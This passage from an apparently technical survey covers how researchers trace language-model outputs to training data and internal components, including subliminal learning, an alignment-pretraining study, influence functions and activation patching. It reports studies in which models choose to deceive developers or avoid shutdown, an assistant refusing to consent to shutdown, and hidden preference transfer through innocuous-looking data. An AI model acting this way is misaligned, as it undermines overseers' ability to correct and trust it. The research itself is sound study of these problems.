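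They then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. They tested one transformer and two recurrent designs, each in a 2-layer and a 12-layer version, and trained each of the six networks with 15 different settings. None of the recurrent networks did better than chance. Transformers also failed when the data lacked burstiness or variety, so neither the architecture nor the data was enough alone.

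This supports a causal claim about small networks, with under a million parameters, learning to label images. The evidence is stronger for the effect of data than for the effect of architecture. The recurrent networks failed to learn the task under every setting tried, but other settings might have worked, and the networks were only roughly matched in size. Their failure also doesn't show that in-context learning requires attention. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) found that networks made only of MLPs did about as well as transformers on small tasks with the same amount of computation. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that training on next-token prediction leads models to adapt to context whatever their architecture. Architecture may still affect how easily a network learns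 to do this, and from which data.

Later work on repetition mostly agrees with the findings about data. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), repetition within a sequence made in-context learning appear about four times sooner. Repetition across training examples made it appear about twice as soon, although too much of this repetition led to solutions that generalised poorly. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports that Wikipedia and large web collections contain many exact repeats of long phrases and argues that these help in-context learning last. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on text with controlled amounts of repetition and found that whether induction heads formed depended on how often and how reliably pairs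 of tokens recurred.

Chan and colleagues compared accuracies, so their results do not show how the successful transformers found and copied the right label. A two-step copying mechanism like the one described earlier would fit the results, but so would other mechanisms.

### The same text in different models

Research on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows that the effect of training text can depend on which model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it for its favourite animal. The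 student can become much more likely to say "cat", although its training data doesn't mention cats.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student started from different parameters. They also proved that, under certain conditions, learning from a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters in the teacher's direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) includes a test with a teacher that was very good at counting letters. After a student copy of the same model learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, its letter-counting accuracy rose from about 27% to 59.8% in the most successful version. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control that learned from an ordinary teacher.

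The student seems to need the same starting parameters as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because a preference changes the teacher's numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, so only a student with similar internal structures could connect the changed numbers with the same preference.

But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found weaker transfer between models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. For the number-list method, the table gives the share of students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain among those students. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The Pythia models have 160 million parameters, and the OLMo models,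 from another openly released family, have about a billion.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same start, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
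| OLMo: different start, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a base model is therefore not necessary for the effect, but makes it much larger. Among the Pythia models, a shared start helped more than a shared data order, while among the OLMo models, shared text helped at least as much as a shared start. The figures come from a search over many training settings, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much fine-tuning that the student had become worse at predicting text in general. They show that transfer between different models can happen, but are weaker evidence of how common it would be in practice.

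Tang and colleagues also found that some Pythia models, released as differing only in their starting parameters, did not use different seeds for those parameters. They trained two replacements and a new copy of the original model, so that all three came from the same computing environment. Anyone who had relied on the released models would have misidentified the factor they were varying.

Sharing a base model isn't enough for transfer either. Nief and colleagues found no transfer with Llama 3.1. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), students based on Llama 3 barely changed, even though the researchers could approximately reconstruct the teacher's instruction from the numbers in the training data. So finding a plausible source in the training data doesn't establish a cause.

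Transfer also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when the addition was of medium size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model with a simple optimiser. Transfer also depends partly on chance. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it varied far more with the number lists the teacher happened to produce than with the student's training seed.

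Researchers can narrow down which feature of the data causes the transfer by changing the data again. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared in the teacher's output. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Apparently, number frequencies alone can transfer much of the preference in the Pythia models, while transfer in the OLMo models depends more on the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

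These experiments support the claim that number lists from a cat-loving teacher raise the probability of "cat" in certain kinds of students, but they don't show what changes inside the student. Nief and colleagues found part of the answer for one model by noticing that the effect depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. After fine-tuning with a standard instruction that contained the model's name, "Qwen", one group of students named the wolf 50.4% of the time when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it was absent. Switching off the added parameters only where the model was processing the word "Qwen" removed most of this kind of effect, because the model's own name triggered the preference it had learned from the numbers.

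### Changing what the training text says about AI

Both lines of research above use small networks or short fine-tuning runs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. They tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly when it acts as an AI assistant.

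Tice and colleagues compared four models. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, a little over 9% of the main training data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding being shut down. The fourth received a similar amount of text in which AI systems face the same kinds of choice and behave well. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with a good and a bad option. They had deliberately written artificial documents for only some of these scenarios.

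| Training text | Bad option, covered scenarios | Bad option, uncovered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar fall on uncovered scenarios means the model hadn't just memorised answers. The rise from 45% to 51% is much weaker evidence because it is small and did not extend to uncovered scenarios.

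Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each kind of text. Their error bars come from eight ways of wording and arranging the questions, so they do not measure variation between training runs. The models with added documents also saw their data in a different order.

A second comparison by Tice and colleagues makes the main result more convincing. They took the model trained on ordinary text when about a tenth of its training remained and added the artificial documents only from then on. The two versions had the same parameters up to that point, so their starting values and the order of earlier texts could not explain any difference between them. Adding the documents late changed behaviour even more than adding them throughout training.

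All four models then went through the same further training to become helpful assistants. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI remained the best. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the bad option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although those documents had slightly raised the rate of bad choices before the further training. The claim that training on text about bad AI makes models behave badly is therefore too general, even for these four models.

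Tice and colleagues interpret the results as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model learns how AI systems supposedly behave and then behaves that way. That is plausible, but the model could also have learned which option documents tend to present as right, regardless of who is choosing. Many of the artificial documents describe an AI considering the bad option and explain why it chose the good one. Adding the same stories with human characters would help separate the two explanations. Studying the models' internals would also help, but Tice and colleagues leave that to future work.

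### From retrained models to the model in use

Each of these training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor. Training each of the four models four more times would take another 320,000 hours. Researchers usually have to choose between training a fairly large model once and training a small one many times. Tice and colleagues chose the first, but their models were still orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones.

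Small models can be informative about larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of how linguistic information develops during training followed almost the same course at all five model sizes they studied. But the only two runs they identified as outliers were at the largest size, so anyone who had studied only the smaller models would have underestimated how much training runs can vary.

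Retraining best supports claims about a population of models, such as those of a certain size trained on a certain kind of text by a certain method. A chatbot in use may belong to a different population. Its developer may not have published the training text, and its later training may be very different from anything in the experiments. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, later training reversed the apparent effect of one kind of document.

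Explaining a particular response is harder still. Suppose a chatbot chooses to deceive its developers, and someone blames stories about deceptive AI in its training text. Tice and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation plausible, but their model trained on almost no discussion of AI still chose the bad option in 31% of covered scenarios, so the chatbot might have made the same choice without the stories.

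Removing a text and retraining can also lead a researcher to miss that text's influence on the original model. If a model trained without the Harry Potter books still completes "Dursleys", it may have learned the name from film reviews, but the original model could still have learned it from the books. Retraining establishes whether the behaviour would have changed without the removed text, and it may not change if the model can learn the same thing from other texts.

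The expected effect of a single page is also tiny compared with the variation between random seeds. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so researchers cannot find out by retraining what one page among trillions of words contributed to a large model.

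## Estimates of what the training data contributed

Retraining a large model to measure what one document contributed is impractical, so researchers usually estimate the document's effect from a model they have already trained. The best-known method is the influence function, which comes from statistics and uses gradients to predict how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less.

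### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training has found the parameter values θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. Adding ε L(z, θ) to J(θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on an example z and ε is a small number, slightly changes how much z counts. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing z.

At the lowest point of the loss, its gradient is zero. The new best parameters, θ(ε), must therefore satisfy

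∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. As ε moves away from zero, the second term pushes the sum away from zero, and the parameters have to move just enough to bring it back. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which they move:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into a movement, so the same push moves them further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in those where it curves steeply.

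The last step goes from the parameters to some quantity of interest f, such as the logit of B on a particular prompt. Multiplying the movement of the parameters by the gradient of f gives

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Removing z should then change f by about −1/N times this influence. Researchers can choose any f that varies smoothly with the parameters, including a measure of what one attention head does.

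### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and gives B a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) whenever a prompt has the form A B … A. Its training set contains ten such prompts, followed by B in eight cases and by another token in two. The average loss is lowest when p equals B's observed frequency, 0.8.

We can now estimate the effect of removing one of the eight examples in which B came next. The loss on that example is −log p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) = −0.2. The Hessian is a single number here, p(1 − p) = 0.16, so dθ/dε = 0.2/0.16 = 1.25. If f is p, its gradient is also 0.16, and the influence is 0.16 × 1.25 = 0.2. With ε = −1/10, p should fall by about 0.02, to 0.78. Retraining on the remaining nine examples gives p = 7/9, or about 0.778.

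The estimate for removing several examples is the sum of their separate estimates, which soon goes wrong:

| Examples with B removed | Estimated p | Exact p after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0 |

The influence function extends the slope at the current training set in a straight line, but the true curve bends. By the seventh removal, the estimate is wrong about the output as well as the probability. It implies that a program that always picks the most probable token would still pick B, but the program would no longer do so.

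### Networks with billions of parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated influences for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of a model that size has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

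EK-FAC treats each layer separately, ignoring how parameters in different layers interact. Within a layer, it builds the large matrix from two small ones, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of about a million entries each replace one with a trillion. The "eigenvalue correction" then re-estimates from data how sharply the loss curves along each direction defined by the small matrices.

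More fundamentally, the derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Large networks have many parameter settings with equally low loss, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a similar matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and add a small positive number to each diagonal entry so that they can invert it.

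Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified the quantity that the modified formula estimates and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing the PBRF directly would involve adjusting the trained model's parameters to raise the loss on one example, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the parameters far from their trained values.

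Bae and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers by removing 20 training examples, one at a time. For a simple MLP, they compared the influence estimates with the actual change in loss on a test image. The correlation was −0.55 when they retrained the network from its initial parameters and 0.22 when they continued training from the final ones. The correlation with the PBRF was 0.98. For a deeper network, the three figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. They concluded that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without an example, which is what people usually want to estimate.

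The difference matters for causal explanation because the PBRF describes the effect of making the finished model slightly worse at one document, not what would have happened if the model had never seen that document. Suppose a few repetitive pages early in training helped an induction head to form, and thousands of later pages kept it in place. Making the finished model slightly worse at the early pages might barely affect the head, even if the head would have formed much later without them. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. They also computed influence only through the MLP parameters, which excludes attention heads. Their method therefore cannot establish whether repetitive text causes induction heads to form.

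Grosse and colleagues' results are more informative about what kinds of text a model draws on. One output they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. This suggests that larger models generalise more abstractly. But the researchers could search only part of the training data. The models they analysed were also smaller than the assistant that gave the reply, and lacked its further training.

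They also found that influence was spread across many passages. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by e, about 2.7. For the eight outputs whose influences they plotted, no passage had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. If the estimates are roughly right, it would be a mistake to name one passage as the source of any of these outputs.

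### Testing the estimates against retraining

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because retraining would have taken too much compute. For smaller models and datasets, researchers can compare predictions with the results of retraining.

A *datamodel* starts from retraining. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure. Researchers train many models on different random subsets of the data and record the output of each on the same prompt. They then fit a formula of the form

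predicted output = b + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

where sᵢ is 1 if the subset included example i and 0 if it did not. The coefficient cᵢ is the example's attribution score. Because datamodels need so many training runs, researchers often use TRAK, a cheaper method that estimates similar scores from gradients.

The *linear datamodelling score* (LDS) tests any method that makes such predictions. The researcher removes a random portion of the training data, say 1%, retrains, and records the output. After doing this for many random portions, they calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means that the method ranked all the retrained models correctly, and a score near 0 means that it did no better than chance. Since the LDS depends only on order, a method can score well and still get the size of every effect wrong.

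*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained far better scores by avoiding the approximations described above. Its method works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in how much each example counts. It removes an example by setting that example's contribution to its batch to zero. Every other example stays in its original batch, which avoids the disruption that deleting examples normally causes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on this method, points out that one such calculation yields predictions for every possible set of removals.

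Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on example instructions and responses. When they removed random 1% subsets of this data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. For an image classifier trained from scratch, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods about 0.25. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because it still predicts the effect of removing data by linear extrapolation.

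This is strong evidence that a counterfactual question about one particular model can be answered. MAGIC holds the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so its predictions are about this model rather than the average over seeds. But explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the method works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on fine-tuning language models, not on training one from scratch, which is when a model learns most of what it knows about the Dursleys.

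Other researchers think attribution should concern the whole range of models that training could have produced. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define an example's influence as how removing it changes the distribution of outputs across training runs with many different random seeds. In a small regression problem, removing one data point made the retrained models disagree much more but hardly changed their average prediction, so a score based on averages would have ranked that point as unimportant.

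Unlike Bae and colleagues, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that a poor match between influence functions and retraining doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because differences between seeds hide the effect of removing one example. They prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long training run gives nearly the same result as the influence function, even when the loss has many low points. In a small network, the correlation between these two results rose to about 0.9 late in training. The proof makes influence functions more credible as estimates of average effects, but it assumes that training settles at a low point, and developers of large models rarely train for that long. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends distributional methods to large language models.

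Influence functions have mostly performed poorly on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they did badly across several tasks and suggested that earlier successes were largely due to the choice of case studies. Barez and colleagues also report that the original form performs poorly in practice. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduced a benchmark that changes one property of the training text at a time, and found that both redundant and distracting text made attribution worse. Scoring each document by its highest-scoring tokens, instead of averaging over all its tokens, improved attribution.

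A high influence score for a large model is better treated as a reason to investigate a document than as a measurement of its effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating the quantity researchers want to know from the approximation they use to estimate it. For a training document, that quantity could be the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model, of rerunning the same training without the document, or of training new models without it.

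### Resemblance, influence and removal

People who trace an output to a document often conflate three claims: that the output resembles the document, that the document has a high estimated influence on the output, and that removing the document would change the output. None of these claims implies either of the others.

Resemblance is by far the easiest to check. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an open model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the data and keeps those made of the least common tokens, which also favours longer stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the prompt and response. For example, when the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World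 Fair, the tool found ten documents containing the same words.

Finding ten such documents doesn't show which of them, if any, the model needed. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output. But they suspect that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, and that suspicion is a reasonable guide to where to look.

A model's output can match a training passage word for word without depending on that passage being in the data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers collected passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every training sequence that shared a phrase of a chosen length with those passages, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed some of the passages exactly. Sometimes shorter fragments remained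 in the data, and sometimes the passage was easy to predict, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

Word-for-word matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke up the matching text, and for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, since the number lists share no words with the answers they make more likely.

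The direct way to test a high influence score is to remove the documents that received it and retrain. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removes the 20, 50 or 100 training samples that a method ranks highest for a generated sentence, retrains, and measures how much worse the new model predicts that sentence. This test is closer to what most people want to know than one that removes random portions of the training data. But the experiment covered only four sentences, and removing 20 samples together doesn't establish what any one of them contributed. Removing samples may also lower an output's probability, for example from 0.80 to 0.78, without changing the output.

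### When no single document is needed

In the one-parameter example, removing any one of the eight training examples in which B came next would not have stopped the model from picking B. Someone who tested them individually could conclude that none mattered to the output, even though the model would never have picked B if all eight were removed.

Training text contains a lot of redundancy, because web text is often copied and many pages state the same facts. Suppose ten documents contain an unusual name, and a model can complete it if at least one of them is in the training data. Removing any one document makes no difference, so each has a score of zero, and the scores add up to zero. But if all ten are removed, the model can no longer complete the name. No formula that adds up separate contributions can represent both results.

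The usual tests would not reveal the error, because they remove data at random. If a researcher removes a random 1% of a large dataset, the chance that the removed portion includes all ten documents is about 1 in 10²⁰. A method could predict the results of such removals almost perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of removing all ten together.

Influence functions also give exact duplicates the same score, because they use only the final parameters. Yet the first copy may have taught the model the name while the tenth changed almost nothing, or a late copy may have restored what the model had begun to forget. As Zhang and colleagues note, methods that add up effects along the training run can give the copies different scores.

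A better approach is to estimate what a group of documents contributed together. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF for a group as the standard against which to judge cheaper estimates. Groups are harder to score than single documents. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation grew sharply as they removed more examples, and that the gap between adjusting a finished model and retraining it from scratch also grew.

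The group has to include everything that could have taught the model the same thing. For "leys" after "urs", it might consist of the Harry Potter books, reviews of them and fan fiction. For the general tendency to complete repeated pairs, it would include a large share of the training data, because repetition is so common in text. It therefore makes little sense to ask which document taught the model to copy, but retraining can test whether repetition in the text did.

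A single copy can still be a cause in a weaker sense, because removing it would have changed the output if the other copies had been missing. But this claim is about a training set the model did not have, and it gives no reason to cite one copy over the others.

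## Interventions on the model's internals

Retraining a large model is expensive, but a researcher with access to a trained model can change one of its activations and run it again in seconds. These experiments provide most of the evidence for claims such as "the model predicted B because an induction head copied it". The conclusions they support depend on which activation the researcher changes, what value replaces it, and whether other parts of the model can do the same job.

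### Probing, ablation and patching

*Probing* does not change the model. A researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the activations at one place, and labels each prompt with some property. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new prompts. For example, they could train a probe on the activations at the position of B to predict the token just before it. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain the identity of the previous token, as they should if a previous-token head has written it there.

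A probe's accuracy is evidence of association, the lowest of Pearl's levels, because later layers may never use the information the probe detects. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) add in their survey of causal methods, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that a probe may detect another property that tends to occur with the labelled one. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe was accurate but *steering* (adding the pattern it had found to the activations) did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

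*Ablation* does change the model. The researcher runs a prompt, records the model's output, and runs the prompt again with one component's output replaced by zeros, by its average over many prompts, or by its output on an unrelated prompt. If the probability of B falls, the component made a difference.

The choice of replacement matters more than it might seem. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. Suppose a neuron has activation a on one prompt and a′ on a partner prompt that calls for the opposite answer. If the researcher sets the neuron to v, the dose is

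λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on the two prompts, and −1 replaces its value with the partner's. When a is 3, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 if a′ is 1, which is well past a full swap, but −0.5 if a′ is −1. Two researchers who both report that they "switched off" a neuron may therefore have applied quite different doses.

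*Activation patching* takes the replacement from a second run that the researcher has chosen for comparison. For the copying example, the working prompt could be A B … A and the failing prompt C B … A, where the model has no earlier A to find. Researchers patch in two directions:

- In *noising*, they copy a component's activation from the failing run into the working run, to find out whether the model still predicts B without the component's normal contribution.
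- In *denoising*, they copy the activation from the working run into the failing run, to find out whether it is enough to restore B.

Researchers can also patch a single path between two components. Suppose they change only what the previous-token head contributes to the induction head's keys. If the induction head then stops attending to B, that is direct evidence that the two heads work together as the five-step description requires.

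Averaging the results of ablation or patching over many prompts estimates the effect of changing part of the model, which is the intervention level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Applying either method to one prompt, with everything else recomputed as normal, shows what the model would have done on that run if that part had been different, which is a counterfactual.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

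*Causal mediation analysis* divides the effect of a change in the prompt into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that does not. Let x be the working prompt and x′ the failing one. Let M(x) be the component's activation on x, and let Y(x, m) be the output of interest when the prompt is x and the component's activation is m. Here the output can be the logit of B minus the logit of some specified alternative. Then

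total effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))

direct effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

The total effect is the difference in the model's output between the two prompts. Noising measures the indirect effect, which is what the working run loses when only this component takes its value from the failing run. The direct effect is the difference that remains when the prompt changes but the component's value does not. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total.

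Denoising measures a different indirect effect, Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′)), which need not equal the one measured by noising. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the working prompt and 0 on the failing one. Noising the induction head lowers the working run to 1, and denoising it raises the failing run to 2. The total effect is 4, and the indirect effect is 3 by noising but 2 by denoising. The difference of 1 depends on the head and something else in the working run together, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

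"Direct" is slightly misleading here because it covers every route that avoids this one component, including routes through dozens of other heads. The same caution applies to a head's effect on the output. A head can add much more to the logit of B than ablating it removes, because later components change their outputs when it is absent.

Both indirect effects involve running the model on one prompt with an activation taken from another. This never happens in ordinary use but is easy to do in an experiment.

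### Two heads, either of which is enough

Imagine a model with two heads, P and Q, that can each copy B. It predicts B if at least one of them is copying. On the working prompt both copy, and on the failing prompt neither does. Writing 1 for "predicts B" and 0 for "doesn't", the experiments come out like this:

| Experiment | Output before | Output after | What someone might conclude from this alone |
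|---|---|---|---|
| Patch P into the failing run | 0 | 1 | P is the mechanism |
| Patch Q into the failing run | 0 | 1 | Q is the mechanism |
| Ablate P in the working run | 1 | 1 | P plays no part |
| Ablate Q in the working run | 1 | 1 | Q plays no part |
| Ablate P and Q in the working run | 1 | 0 | The model needs at least one of them |

Heads P and Q do all the copying between them, but someone who only ablated heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If they only denoised, and stopped after P, they would conclude that P was the only copying head. Mediation analysis doesn't help if it uses one head at a time. With noising, each head has an indirect effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1, as though the whole effect bypassed it. With denoising, each has an indirect effect of 1, and the two add up to twice the total effect.

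The errors reverse if the model needs both heads, because patching one head into the failing run restores nothing, while ablating either one breaks the working run. Researchers therefore need to patch in both directions to tell whether one head is enough or both are needed, and to ablate both heads together to find out whether anything else in the model can do the job. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that finding a set of components sufficient to change a behaviour doesn't show that the model needs them, or that no other set would be sufficient.

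Testing combinations of components soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use heavily for this work, has 144 attention heads. These form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million sets of three, not counting combinations that include MLPs.

### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy of this kind is common in real models. The standard example is *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three *name-mover heads* copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the difference between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had labelled backups, compensate for most of the loss.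 Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can reliably find such backups. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, the same gradient, and no effect when ablated. They differ only after the primary heads are removed. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each candidate with the primary heads present and again with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows.

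They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of the original three heads and not to damage in general.

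Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show how far ordinary scores can mislead on the same task. Measured by noising, the backup heads had an indirect effect of 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14, so the backups looked more important than the heads they back up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held various later components at their normal values while patching, so that these could not compensate. The primary heads then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

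Holding components fixed works well for a dormant backup, because fixing it at its normal value keeps it dormant. It would not have helped with P and Q, because both heads are already copying in the working run. Fixing Q at its normal value leaves it copying, so ablating P still changes nothing. Only patching both at once reveals what they do. This is partly why the method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues averages over many sets of components.

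Ahmad and colleagues argue that a component that seems to step in after an ablation was not a dormant backup but was already acting beforehand, in the opposite direction. They call it a *counterweight*. Suppose an induction head adds 3 to the logit of B and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 1. If the head instead adds 3 and a dormant backup adds 2 only when the head is ablated, the logit also falls by 1, so the ablation doesn't show which mechanism is present.

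Removing half of the head's signal can distinguish a counterweight from a backup. A counterweight that responds in proportion to the signal would subtract 1 instead of 2, so the logit would fall by 0.5. A backup that activates only when the signal is almost gone would add nothing, so the logit would fall by 1.5.

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models that had to judge whether factual statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the difference between "true" and "false". They changed the dose to these neurons in steps and measured what each later component contributed to the verdict. On the dormant-backup account, the contribution should stay flat and then jump. On theirs, it should follow a straight line,

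contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes independently of the neurons and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others to within about 9% of each component's range. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

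This is good evidence that much self-repair is not a switch. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about components in general. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and testing a few intermediate doses can't rule out every smooth curve.

The dispute affects how to explain a single output. A dormant backup did not influence the model's choice of "Mary", so an explanation can leave it out. A counterweight made "Mary" less likely, so it was one of the causes, and the name-mover heads contributed more than the ablation suggested.

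### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units that may each do several things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to explain an output in terms of smaller units called *features*. These are patterns of activation that people can often describe, such as "the text is about Texas", and only a few are present at a time. To build a graph, researchers train an extra network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, then substitute it for the MLPs to get a *replacement model*.

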